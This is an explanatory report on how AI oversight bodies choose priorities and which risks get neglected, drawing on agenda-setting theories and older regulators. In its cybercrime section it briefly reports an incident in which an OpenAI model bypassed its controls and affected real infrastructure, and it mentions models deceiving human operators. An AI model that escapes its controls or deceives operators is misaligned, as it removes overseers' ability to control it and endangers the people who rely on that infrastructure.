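# How AI oversight bodies set their agendas and which risks get crowded out

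## What AI oversight bodies do and what it means to set their agendas

AI oversight bodies are public organisations that supervise, test or set standards for artificial intelligence. Some can take companies to court, while others can only ask for cooperation. They can work on problems ranging from voice-cloning fraud to the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but no government has hired enough people to work on everything at once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference with one co-lead from the University of Cambridge, bases its advice on the premise that resources and public attention are limited, so officials have to trade some risks off against others.

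Those trades determine a body's agenda, the set of problems to which it devotes staff, money and formal action in a given period. A minister may mention a problem in every speech, but if nobody works on it, it is not on the agenda in this sense.

### Four kinds of body

A regulator enforces law. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, whose duty under the Take It Down Act bears directly on AI. The act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large platforms, opened a complaints website and began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026. It also wrote to 12 websites offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns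 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), the agency alleged that these sites gave victims no way to request removal.

A safety institute studies and tests advanced models, usually without power to compel anyone. Britain founded the best-known one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) lists its three initial functions as evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. Ministers also specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the American and Japanese institutes of the time had much the same design, with technical staff,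 a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers.

A standards agency, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes methods and guidance for others to adopt. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and defines each risk in relation to the setting in which people use the system.

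A political task force is a group of senior officials whom a head of government assembles to coordinate policy, often against a deadline. On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead one called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

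Real oversight bodies mix these types. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator with a safety unit inside it, and the American safety institute began as part of NIST.

### What a mandate compels and what leaders choose

A mandate is the law, order or ministerial instruction that defines what a body must or may work on. The required work can be quite a small part of the mandate.

Congress required the FTC to police intimate images and set the date by which platforms had to comply. The agency's chairman cannot drop the subject, but its leadership decides how many investigators to assign and whether to pursue a social network or a nudify site first. The FTC can also choose subjects itself. In its inquiry into companion chatbots, it asked AI companies what they had done to evaluate the safety of these products and to limit harm to children and teenagers. It needed no new law because it used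 its "6(b)" authority, a general power to demand information from companies. Chairman Andrew Ferguson called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC", and in the same sentence gave equal weight to innovation.

In July 2026, the FTC turned its attention to companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI legislation in Colorado and other states. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* covers a proposed policy statement warning that these companies risk deceiving consumers. The FTC has pursued deception for decades, but this target was new.

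A minister set the British institute's mission, as Congress had set the FTC's. In a policy paper presented to Parliament, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, said the mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute could adjust its activities within that mission as the field changed. The broad wording leaves the director a lot of discretion, since a model's unexpected skill in chemistry and its unexpected effect on lonely users would both count as surprises. Because the mission is set out in a minister's paper rather than an Act, a later minister can narrow it without a vote.

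The Super Intelligence Force is the body most closely tied to a single politician, President Trump. At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, its members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock, and commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those that serve both peaceful and harmful ends), and model control and accountability, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The meeting did not take up any new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Consumer harm is not a separate subject of the report, even though Trump had promised that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and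 Ferguson, one of the force's four leaders, ranks child safety among his top priorities at the FTC.

### Where an agenda can be seen

Outsiders rarely see an oversight body choose its priorities, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as mission statements, research plans and hiring. Mission statements are the easiest to find and the least binding. Research plans name particular problems, and a few rank them. Araujo and colleagues single out NIST's plan for global work on AI standards, which lists priority topics and briefly explains how they were ranked. Hiring shows what a body will be able to do for years to come. When the American and British institutes recruited Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both known for research on making advanced models safe, they gained expertise that they could not easily apply to, say, welfare fraud.

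Published budgets are limited evidence of a body's priorities because they usually give its total funding, not how the money is divided between risks. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American one's at $10 million for 2024 and 2025. Neither figure shows how much went to bioweapons or to bias. Enforcement cases are more specific, but only bodies with enforcement powers can bring them, and they over-represent harms that leave an identifiable victim and a paper trail.

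An oversight body's plans can differ from its published work. The British government's 2023 paper named four areas for the institute's early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the security of systems and their safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy, biased outputs, psychological effects and systemic discrimination. The evaluations published by May 2024, as Araujo and colleagues summarise them, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and how easily safeguards could be bypassed. They left out societal impacts. Staff may well have been working on that area without publishing, and the institute's research page did mention work on "societal resilience". The gap is therefore a reason to look at staffing and spending before concluding that the institute neglected societal impacts.

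### Present harm and frontier risk

Most disputes over these agendas pit present harms against frontier risks. A present harm is damage that deployed AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or abuse images. A frontier risk is possible large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as aid to weapons makers, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The labels are useful because officials and their critics argue in these terms, but many problems fit both.

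Cybercrime, for example, covers very different risks. In 2023 the British government listed "aiding in cyber-criminality" among dual-use capabilities, alongside biological science and weapons acquisition, and said the risk could grow as systems improved. By November 2026 the World Internet Conference judged the evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud strong and the actual harm substantial. Its examples include campaigns, recorded by the FBI since April 2025, in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. The same report also covers autonomous intrusion. Frontier models given explicit instructions and network access have carried out multistep attacks by themselves on practice networks without active defences, and in one 2026 incident an OpenAI model bypassed its controls and affected real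 infrastructure. A team working on "AI and cybercrime" could spend its year on either voice scams or autonomous intrusion, and a count of documents by topic would not show which.

Manipulation by chatbots is even harder to classify. The 2023 British list includes it in three of its four areas: persuasion by malicious actors under dual-use capabilities, manipulation of users under societal impacts, and deception of human operators under loss of control. Alleged harm from chatbots has also already led to legal action. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who allege that conversations with ChatGPT led to a harmful psychological dependence and that the product gave their son explicit instructions and encouragement for suicide. The World Internet Conference discusses companion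 chatbots under social and structural risks, which it finds cause limited harm at present and have effects that build up slowly. The FTC, however, considered the same products urgent enough to open a formal inquiry.

The line between frontier risk and present harm also moves. As capabilities spread from a few laboratories to anyone with a laptop, a danger that evaluators had seen only in tests can become one that the police deal with. The World Internet Conference sorts risk situations by urgency and potential consequences, and expects their positions to change depending on how widely capabilities spread and how good safeguards are. A body that kept the same people on cyber work from 2023 to 2026 could therefore appear, in measurements over time, to have shifted from frontier risk to present harm.

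### Neglect, crowding out and lock-in

A risk is neglected when it receives little attention, for whatever reason. Judging whether a risk is neglected requires a view of how much attention it deserves and knowledge of who else is working on it. Araujo and colleagues report the complaint that safety institutes specialise too narrowly and leave out fairness and bias. They answer partly that sector agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own sectors, while advanced models change so fast that they need a dedicated body. The British institute similarly promised to concentrate its research on work that others could not or did not take up. This defence holds only if another agency has the staff and powers to do the work left out. If none does, each body can say that the risk falls outside its mandate, and nobody addresses it.

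Crowding out is the narrower claim that a risk receives less attention than it would have had because that attention went to another risk or goal. People can easily misread a smaller share of staff as proof of crowding out. For example, a hypothetical body has 100 staff, with 50 working on discrimination by hiring software and 50 on AI aid to weapons makers. The government doubles the staff to 200, and managers assign 150 of them to weapons. Discrimination's share of the staff falls from 50% to 25%, but the same 50 people still work on it.

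If the body instead stays at 100 people and managers move 25 of them from discrimination to weapons, the share is again 25%. But this time the discrimination team has lost half its members and will have to drop investigations it could have run before.

Even in the second case, we can't tell from staffing figures alone whether the push on weapons crowded out work on discrimination. The amount crowded out is *B\** − *B*, where *B* is the actual staff working on discrimination and *B\** is the staff there would have been without the push. Nobody observes *B\**, and it can differ between cases with the same staffing figures, depending on what led to those figures.

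| What happened | Total staff | Weapons | Discrimination (*B*) | Discrimination's share | Discrimination without the push (*B\**) | Crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth; the treasury paid for new posts only because of weapons | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 50 | 0 |
| Growth; the posts were coming anyway, for an even split | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 100 | 50 |
| Fixed staff; managers moved 25 people to weapons | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25% | 50 | 25 |
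| Fixed staff; 25 discrimination posts were already due to move to another agency | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25% | 25 | 0 |

Discrimination's share is 25% in every row. The largest loss comes in a row where nobody left the team. (The example works equally well the other way round, with a scandal over hiring software drawing people off weapons.)

Proving crowding out would therefore require three things besides a falling share. The two risks would have to compete for the same resource, such as a common budget, a limited pool of engineers or the director's time. The gain for one would have to come before or together with the loss for the other. Most importantly, there would have to be a credible estimate of *B\**. A budget or work plan drafted before the new priority arrived could provide one, but an internal order to reassign staff would be a better source.

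Another source of evidence is a comparable body that never received the new priority. Suppose its discrimination team shrank from 50 to 40 over the same years, while the discrimination team at the body that prioritized weapons shrank from 50 to 25. If the two teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount, ten of the 25 departures would probably have happened anyway, and the other 15 can be attributed to crowding out. That assumption is hard to meet with AI bodies. Araujo and colleagues counted only seven jurisdictions with institute-like bodies in 2024, and these differed widely in funding, powers and purpose.

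Showing that a risk was crowded out also requires ruling out other explanations. The harm may have declined, a court may have removed the body's power to act on it, or a new minister may have dropped the subject out of dislike. In that last case, the risk lost attention but no other risk gained it.

Lock-in occurs when an early choice of priorities makes later change difficult, so the choice remains after the reasons for it have lapsed. The obstacles can be legal, as when only Congress can lift a duty that Congress imposed, or practical, as when a body's specialised staff, testing software and working relations with companies are suited to its earlier priorities. A priority's long duration is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, since a body may keep working on bioweapons for ten years because the danger has lasted ten years. Stronger evidence would show that the original reason had lapsed,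 that officials wanted to change course, and that an identifiable obstacle stopped them.

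## Theories of how issues win official attention and keep it

Political scientists studied how governments choose among problems long before AI became one of them. Most of their theories start from scarcity. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks the usual question of why some problems reach the agenda and others don't, given that policymakers face more complex problems than their attention and resources can cover. Theorists disagree about the answer and about how long a problem stays on the agenda.

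### Problems, solutions and politics

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of how issues win official attention. After more than 240 interviews in and around the US federal government, mostly about health and transport, he doubted that officials define a problem, then look for solutions and then pick one. He described three streams of activity that run side by side, largely independent of each other. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013), the updated edition of his book, has a chapter on each stream.

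The problem stream holds the conditions that people have come to think government should address. Officials notice them through routine statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and sudden, visible "focusing events". The policy stream holds proposals. Specialists suggest them, combine them and drop most of them, in what Kingdon calls the "policy primeval soup". A proposal survives if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values and seems likely to be accepted by the budget office and the public. The politics stream holds the national mood, organised interests, election results and changes of personnel.

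A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity. A disaster or a new minister can open one. The people who join the three are called policy entrepreneurs. They have put time and reputation into a proposal and have often waited years for a problem to attach it to, so the solution may be older than the problem it is supposed to solve.

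Kingdon also distinguishes the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A scandal or an election alone can put a subject on the longer list, but reaching the shorter one usually requires a problem, a proposal and political support together. An oversight body's agenda, defined as the subjects that receive its staff, money and formal action, is closer to the shorter list.

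Kingdon's theory predicts that, after a shock, oversight bodies assign staff to risks that already have a workable remedy, which may not include the risk that caused the shock. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and a new minister wants a response within weeks. If researchers have already built a test for emotional dependence, the national safety institute can adopt it at once. Otherwise, the institute may need a year to build one, and by then the minister has turned to other issues. Meanwhile, a team with a finished test for hazardous chemistry can present it as part of the response to public alarm about chatbots.

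DeLeo and colleagues stress that the framework is for ambiguous situations, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Chatbot manipulation is a good example, since British officials listed it under three different headings in 2023. The framework's weakness is that an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political change after the event, and call the moment a window. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that Kingdon does not make clear who acts in each stream or how those actors interact. Anyone who applies the framework to AI, as Daniel Schiff has done with American policy documents, needs to identify those actors and date their proposals to make the framework falsifiable.

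### Long stability and sudden jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why policy on a subject can stay nearly the same for decades and then change almost completely within a few years. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

One theory holds that a legislature or cabinet can discuss only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of officials, legislators and companies. Each community shares a policy image, a settled way of understanding its subject, and makes only small adjustments while that image holds. People who lose inside the community look for another venue, such as a court, a rival committee or a different level of government, where an image less favourable to the existing policy might win. If they succeed, publicity from the new venue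 spreads the new image and attracts more venues. Top leaders then take up the subject themselves, and policy changes sharply. Afterwards a new community forms around the new arrangement.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner put more weight on attention than they had before, arguing that organisations, like people, can attend closely to only a few things at once. Officials therefore underreact to most of the information they receive, and when a problem becomes impossible to ignore, they correct for years of neglect in one go.

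Even a problem that grows steadily can produce sudden jumps in staffing. If a risk requires two more staff each year, but managers notice only when the shortfall reaches ten, they will hire nobody for four years and ten people in the fifth. Someone who saw only the hiring figures would look for a dramatic event in the fifth year, though none occurred.

Researchers can test this idea with budgets. If officials weighed many independent pieces of information each year and adjusted spending in proportion, the yearly changes should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), because sums of many independent influences tend towards that shape. If officials ignore most information and then overcorrect, there should be more tiny and enormous changes than in a normal distribution, and fewer moderate ones. The usual measure of this pattern is kurtosis, *κ* = E[(*x* − *μ*)⁴]/*σ*⁴, where *x*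 is a yearly percentage change, *μ* the average change and *σ* the standard deviation. The fourth power gives rare large changes heavy weight. A normal distribution has *κ* = 3, and higher values usually mean fatter tails.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the tall peak and fat tails in American federal budgets since the Second World War, and later in the budgets of several other democracies. This is strong evidence against smooth, proportional adjustment, but weaker evidence that limited attention is the cause, because other processes produce the same shape. For example, changes in 90% of budget lines might have a standard deviation of two percentage points, while changes in the other 10%, such as disaster relief and bank rescues, have one of 20 points. Even if each line's changes followed a normal distribution around zero and officials overlooked nothing, the pooled changes would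 have a kurtosis of about 25.

If punctuated equilibrium holds for AI oversight bodies, the number of staff assigned to a given risk should hardly change from year to year and then shift by a large fraction at once. The shift should come when senior politicians take up the subject directly or when its image changes, for instance when people start to see companion chatbots as a danger to children rather than a convenience. Nobody can run the budget test on these bodies yet. The British institute dates only from November 2023, and a handful of annual totals that aren't broken down by risk can't show how often extreme changes occur.

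### What happens when the public gets bored

Both theories deal mainly with people in and around government, whereas the economist Anthony Downs started from the public. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that most American domestic "crises" reflect a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom more than any change in real conditions.

Before the cycle starts, the problem already exists and alarms some experts, but most people pay no attention. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public, which also becomes confident that a determined society can fix the problem quickly. After a while people learn what they would have to give up to fix it, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. For example, car owners who dislike smog still like the cars that help cause it. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others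 get bored, and about this time a newer issue usually replaces the problem in public attention. The problem then gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

The twilight differs from the original obscurity because organisations created while the public was enthusiastic still exist. Downs's example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran anti-poverty programmes. It still existed after poverty had faded as a central issue, though with far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. Downs concluded that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort than problems the public has not yet discovered.

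*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether the cycle appears in the structure of the American government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. For example, two thirds of the changes in environmental organisations came in the 1970s. Peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In five areas where the comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

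That average makes the theory look slightly stronger than it is. Education is one of the five areas, but the paper's table puts its peak in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, so there is no later decade to compare. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, isn't among the five. It had 17% of its changes in the 1930s and then 11%, 21% and 17% in the three decades after the peak, which is no lasting rise. Defence fits the theory much better, with 3% in the 1930s and between 7% and 20% in each decade after its wartime peak. The data count reorganisations, so an agency that did the same work for 30 years without being reorganised would show no activity.

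Downs names three conditions for a problem to go through the cycle: only a minority suffers from it, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it has no lasting power to excite. Discrimination by hiring software meets all three fairly well. Frontier risk fits less neatly. Few people suffer from it today, but a catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone, and the public may never lose interest in machines escaping human control. Downs also thought that a problem is usually worse before the public notices it than afterwards. He had racism, poverty and malnutrition in mind, and there is no reason to expect the same of a technology whose capabilities keep growing.

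If Downs is right, an AI body founded at the height of public alarm will survive when the public loses interest, but with too little money for the task its founders announced. Public attention would then help explain when governments create such bodies, but would be much less useful for explaining what their staff do five years later.

### How one risk beats an equal one

Downs does not explain why the public takes up one problem and passes over another that is just as bad. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose a mechanism based on the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. When people talk about a danger, they give each other examples of it, which makes it seem more likely, so they talk about it more.

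The paper distinguishes two processes in such a cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe. The two processes reinforce each other. In one of the paper's illustrations, A and B say that a waste site is dangerous. C has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid seeming stupid or callous. D hears all three, doesn't know that C is pretending, and becomes sincerely alarmed.

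In a standard textbook model of informational cascades, people who reason sensibly can still agree on the wrong answer. Ten officials judge in turn whether a new AI risk is serious, and either answer is equally likely at the outset. Each has seen a separate private report that is right two times out of three, and each hears the earlier judgements. If the first two officials say "serious", the third should agree even if her own report points the other way, because two reports outweigh one. The same applies to everyone after her, so private reports no longer affect anyone's answer. The first two reports are both wrong one time in nine. If the first two officials disagree, the process starts again with the next two. With enough officials, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. An outsider would mistake ten matching opinions for ten independent pieces of evidence.

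Kuran and Sunstein's most important claim for agenda-setting is that the same facts can support very different patterns of belief. One risk can attract enormous attention and tight regulation while people accept another, which experts consider equivalent, as a normal part of life. They cite nuclear power, which is widely accepted in France and feared in the United States. Small early events can decide which pattern takes hold, and what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs try to create those events by publicising striking cases. These entrepreneurs can work for companies, charities, newspapers or the government. A side with less money and fewer votes can win if it times its campaign well, which simple theories of interest-group strength tend not to account for.

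If cascades shape an AI oversight body's agenda, its priorities will follow the most memorable cases, and its officials will express more agreement in public than in private. The second prediction could in principle be tested with internal minutes or later interviews, which would show whether staff kept doubts out of official statements. A cascade can also produce false calm. In another of the paper's examples, someone hides her worry to avoid annoying a powerful newspaper columnist who has dismissed the danger. Staff at an institute that depends on AI companies for access to their models could have similar reasons to keep quiet.

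Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-ignored problems, but they want civil servants to be better insulated from mass pressure, along with peer review and a public database of scientific information about risks. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein's work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object that fights over risk are also fights over competing cultural visions of society. On that view, an expert body that overrides public fears may be taking sides on values while believing it is correcting mistakes. The objection matters for AI because weighing the harm of a discriminatory hiring system against a small chance of disaster is not a purely technical question.

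### Work that arrives without a cascade

The theories so far concern problems that make news, but much of a regulator's work does not. In November 2014, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters convened about 30 academics, practitioners and officials in Washington to discuss how agencies choose their work. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Agenda-Setting* (2014), their account of the day, cites research by Connor Raso and Bill West finding that specific requests and deadlines from Congress account for about a third of agency rules. Most of the remaining rules are small amendments that come from informal contact between agency staff and the businesses they regulate. One participant suggested separating a little "a" agenda of routine changes from a big "A" Agenda of major policy choices.

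*Agenda-Setting in the Regulatory State* (Coglianese and Walters, 2016) draws two distinctions, one between mandatory and discretionary agendas and the other between high-salience initiatives and workaday activity. Either kind of agenda can include either kind of work. The rule on intimate images that Congress required the FTC to enforce is mandatory and highly salient. A technical correction to a reporting form is usually discretionary, and it goes unnoticed outside the industry.

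Counts of rules measure effort only roughly. One major rule can occupy more lawyers than 50 amendments, so the big "A" Agenda may take up a much larger share of an agency's budget than of its list of rules. The bigger difficulty is that a researcher who wants to explain why one risk reached the agenda also has to explain why others did not, and there are few documents about problems that officials kept off the agenda or never considered. Coglianese and Walters call these non-decisions.

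Legislators use deadlines to push their own subjects up the list, but they don't fully control the outcome. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) studied every American rule with a statutory deadline in the government's official list of planned regulations from 1995 to 2012. Their theory is that timing depends on how feasible a rule is, how much capacity the agency has and how much its managers expect delay to hurt them. Agencies most need information from outsiders during early drafting. Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski note that scholars usually treat this stage as a "black box" and assume that politics and well-organised groups dominate it. That assumption about capture needs its own evidence.

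Safety institutes don't write rules, but they could easily acquire a little "a" agenda of routine work. Companies ask for tests before they release a model, other institutes ask for joint exercises, and ministers ask for briefings. If Coglianese and Walters' account applies to AI bodies, requests like these and legal duties will take up most of their time. Public alarm and elections would then change a small number of visible projects and leave the routine work largely as it was.

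### Risks that are easy to score

Many regulators try to limit the influence of pressure and habit by ranking risks with numbers. In risk-based regulation, officials decide what to protect, estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, combine the two estimates into a score, and send inspectors where the scores are highest. The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin examined this method in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010) and reported that regulators in a wide range of countries had adopted it for the environment, food safety, workplaces, finance and pensions.

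Risk scoring appeals to officials because they can use the scores to explain why they visited one firm and not another. Black and Baldwin argue that some of the method's limits come from the risk framework itself. Scoring requires data, which exist mostly for familiar harms at identifiable firms. It is therefore easy to leave out new risks and risks that build up across many firms without any one of them looking dangerous.

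Suppose a hypothetical agency scores risks by expected damage per year. Voice-cloning fraud has a 90% chance of costing £20 million, so it scores £18 million. An AI system that breaks into power networks by itself would cost £1 billion, and experts put the yearly chance anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, so it scores between £1 million and £50 million. It outranks fraud if the chance is above 1.8%, and nobody knows whether it is. The agency can choose a probability, which then decides the ranking, or leave the risk unscored, which gives it no priority.

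The bias can also work against concerns such as humiliation, distrust and unfair treatment, which, like frontier risk, are hard to price. A safety institute can measure how many steps of a cyberattack a model completes, but it has no equally simple test of whether the model makes lonely people lonelier. The British institute's early published tests did not cover societal impacts. This fits the pattern, but it is equally consistent with managers thinking the area less urgent.

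In *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2016) argue that no regulator can avoid normative and political choices when identifying, selecting and ranking risks. In the example, the agency chose to count pounds, and the ranking might have been different if it had counted people harmed. An AI body that adopts scoring will therefore probably drift towards well-measured risks, and its officials may come to describe the result as objective.

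### Why early choices last

Oversight bodies take years to build up test suites, specialists and data, which then constrain what they choose to do next. Political scientists call this path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that many writers use the term to mean only that history matters. He prefers to reserve it for processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes another step along it more likely. The benefits of continuing grow relative to the alternatives, so switching gets harder with time.

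Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies, and each has a fairly direct counterpart in an AI oversight body. Set-up costs are large when an institute builds a secure laboratory for testing models on biological questions, but the next biological test is then cheap. Learning effects appear as staff get better at that kind of test. Coordination effects arise when allies, such as institutes abroad and companies at home, adopt the same methods, so that a body that changed course could no longer compare results with them. Adaptive expectations affect hiring because young researchers train for the field they expect governments to fund, and the next recruitment round brings in more of them.

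Politics also makes priorities hard to change. A safety institute that backs the wrong priority has no direct competitor, unlike a company, which may lose customers to a rival if it backs the wrong technology. Politicians focus on the short term, and a director who retrains a team bears the burden now for benefits that a successor will enjoy. Legal text is the most rigid obstacle. Pierson notes that political institutions usually have a strong built-in bias towards the status quo, and a duty written into an Act stays until a majority finds the time to repeal it.

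The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that path dependence matters only if someone could have done better with the information available at the time. They think such cases are rare in markets, since investors profit from spotting the better path. Pierson replies that nobody can buy shares in a better-designed public institution, so this correction hardly applies to politics. He also thinks unavoidable mistakes deserve study if the aim is to explain events. Both of Pierson's points seem right for explaining how an AI body arrived at its priorities. But Liebowitz and Margolis have a good case for asking what officials could have known before blaming them for a choice.

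On Pierson's account, an AI body's work in its first years should predict its later work better than current levels of danger or public concern do. A new government would find the body's expertise much harder to change than its name.

### An urn with two risks

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with a Pólya urn, a simple probability model. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another ball of the same colour. If red stands for frontier risk, blue for present harm, and each added ball for a new post at an oversight body, then in this model the chance of the next post going to a risk equals that risk's current share of the posts.

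The first draw is red with probability 1/2. There are then two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The probability of two reds in a row is therefore 1/3, and the same is true of two blues. So after two draws, luck alone gives one risk a lead of 3 to 1 in two thirds of cases.

If both draws were red, three of the four balls are now red, and the expected share of red stays at three quarters however many draws follow. To see why, suppose *r* of the *n* balls are red. The next draw adds a red ball with probability *r*/*n*, so the expected number of red balls afterwards is *r* + *r*/*n*, which equals *r*(*n* + 1)/*n*. Dividing by the new total, *n* + 1, gives an expected share of *r*/*n*, which was the share before the draw. The same reasoning applies to every later draw.

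Three quarters is the average long-run share of red balls across many such urns, and any single urn may settle at a different share. If an urn starts with three red balls and one blue, the long-run red share *x* has probability density 3*x*². Despite red's early lead, the chance that blue ends up with the majority is therefore (1/2)³, or one in eight.

Over time, red's share almost certainly stops moving. A single blue draw cuts it from 75% to 60% when the count is 3 red to 1 blue, but only to about 74.3% when the count is 75 to 25.

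Pierson concludes from models like this that the order of events is crucial, but Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the Pólya urn doesn't quite show that. If three of the first four draws are red and one is blue, the urn holds four red balls and two blue, and the odds for the next draw are the same whatever order the colors came in. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of path, because only the totals matter. The difference is testable for an AI body. If only totals matter, two institutes with the same mix of staff should make similar hiring choices even if one began with bioweapons and the other with bias. If order matters, the founding team should have a lasting effect that the current staff list doesn't show, perhaps through the software or habits it passed on.

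Page also describes a balancing urn, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. After two red draws this urn holds one red ball and three blue, so the next draw is red with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4. In the long run the shares return to half and half.

Something similar could happen in politics if every success for frontier risk led campaigners against present harms to organise, and vice versa. The same two early decisions would then make a third in the same direction less likely.

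Several things that happen to real oversight bodies break the model:

- **Outside shocks.** A scandal that brings in ten blue posts at once cuts red's share from 75% to 21% if the urn holds four balls, and only to 68% if it holds 100. An early shock can undo a lead that the same shock would barely dent later.
- **New mandates.** Suppose that Congress reserves every second new post for blue and leaves the others to the usual draw. Red's share then drifts towards zero however large its lead, although the number of red posts keeps growing.
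- **Budget growth.** The urn gains one ball per draw. If the treasury instead pays for a whole new unit with its own mix of specialists, the old shares have no influence on the new posts.

A fixed budget changes the result even more. To keep the urn at four balls, a manager adds a ball of the drawn colour after each draw and then removes one ball at random. Eventually only one colour remains, and if three of the four balls are red at the start, that colour is red with probability 3/4. One team therefore disappears, whereas no team ever shrinks in the original urn. This supports Page's wider argument that constraints, including budgets, can cause path dependence that people usually attribute to increasing returns.

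### Where the theories disagree

The theories overlap a good deal, but on five questions they give different answers about an AI oversight body.

| Factor | One prediction | A rival prediction | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Kuran and Sunstein: staff follow the most memorable cases | Coglianese and Walters: routine and mandatory work hardly moves | Staff hours before and after a scandal |
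| Data | Black and Baldwin: well-measured risks gain, even without publicity | Kingdon: data matter only when a remedy and political support are ready | Risks that gained good data in a politically quiet year |
| Outside pressure | Kingdon: advocates with a finished proposal win quickly when a window opens | Baumgartner and Jones: pressure has little effect for years, then a great deal | Dates of proposals, campaigns and staffing changes |
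| Elections | Kingdon: a change of government opens a window for new priorities | Pierson: expertise, tools and law keep the old ones in place | Work plans and job advertisements on either side of an election |
| Persistence | Pierson: an early lead feeds on itself | Page's balancing urn: a lead provokes opposition and shrinks | Whether the leading risk's share of new posts rises or falls |

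## What older regulators show about neglected risks

AI oversight bodies are too new to show what happens when officials neglect a risk for ten years. Older regulators have longer records, some of which official inquiries have examined closely. The four cases here come from environmental protection, disaster relief, nuclear power and banking. In each, officials concentrated on one danger and gave another little attention, and in three of them a disaster followed.

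### Ranking 31 environmental problems

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work in 1970, its most pressing problems were obvious: smoke, raw sewage and industrial chemicals. By the mid-1980s it also faced radon gas in homes, acid rain, hazardous waste and the build-up of carbon dioxide. Morgenstern (1987), who ran the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, explained in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* why officials rarely weighed these problems against each other. Congress had passed nine major environmental laws, some with very specific goals and dates, and the EPA could not meet them all. It got no credit for missing one goal to work on a more important one. Homeowners who wanted a nearby waste site cleaned up didn't care about the agency's other priorities. Established programmes had loyal staff, outside supporters and years of data to justify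 more spending, while new problems had none of these. Budget discussions therefore covered small increases and cuts but didn't examine the much larger existing programmes.

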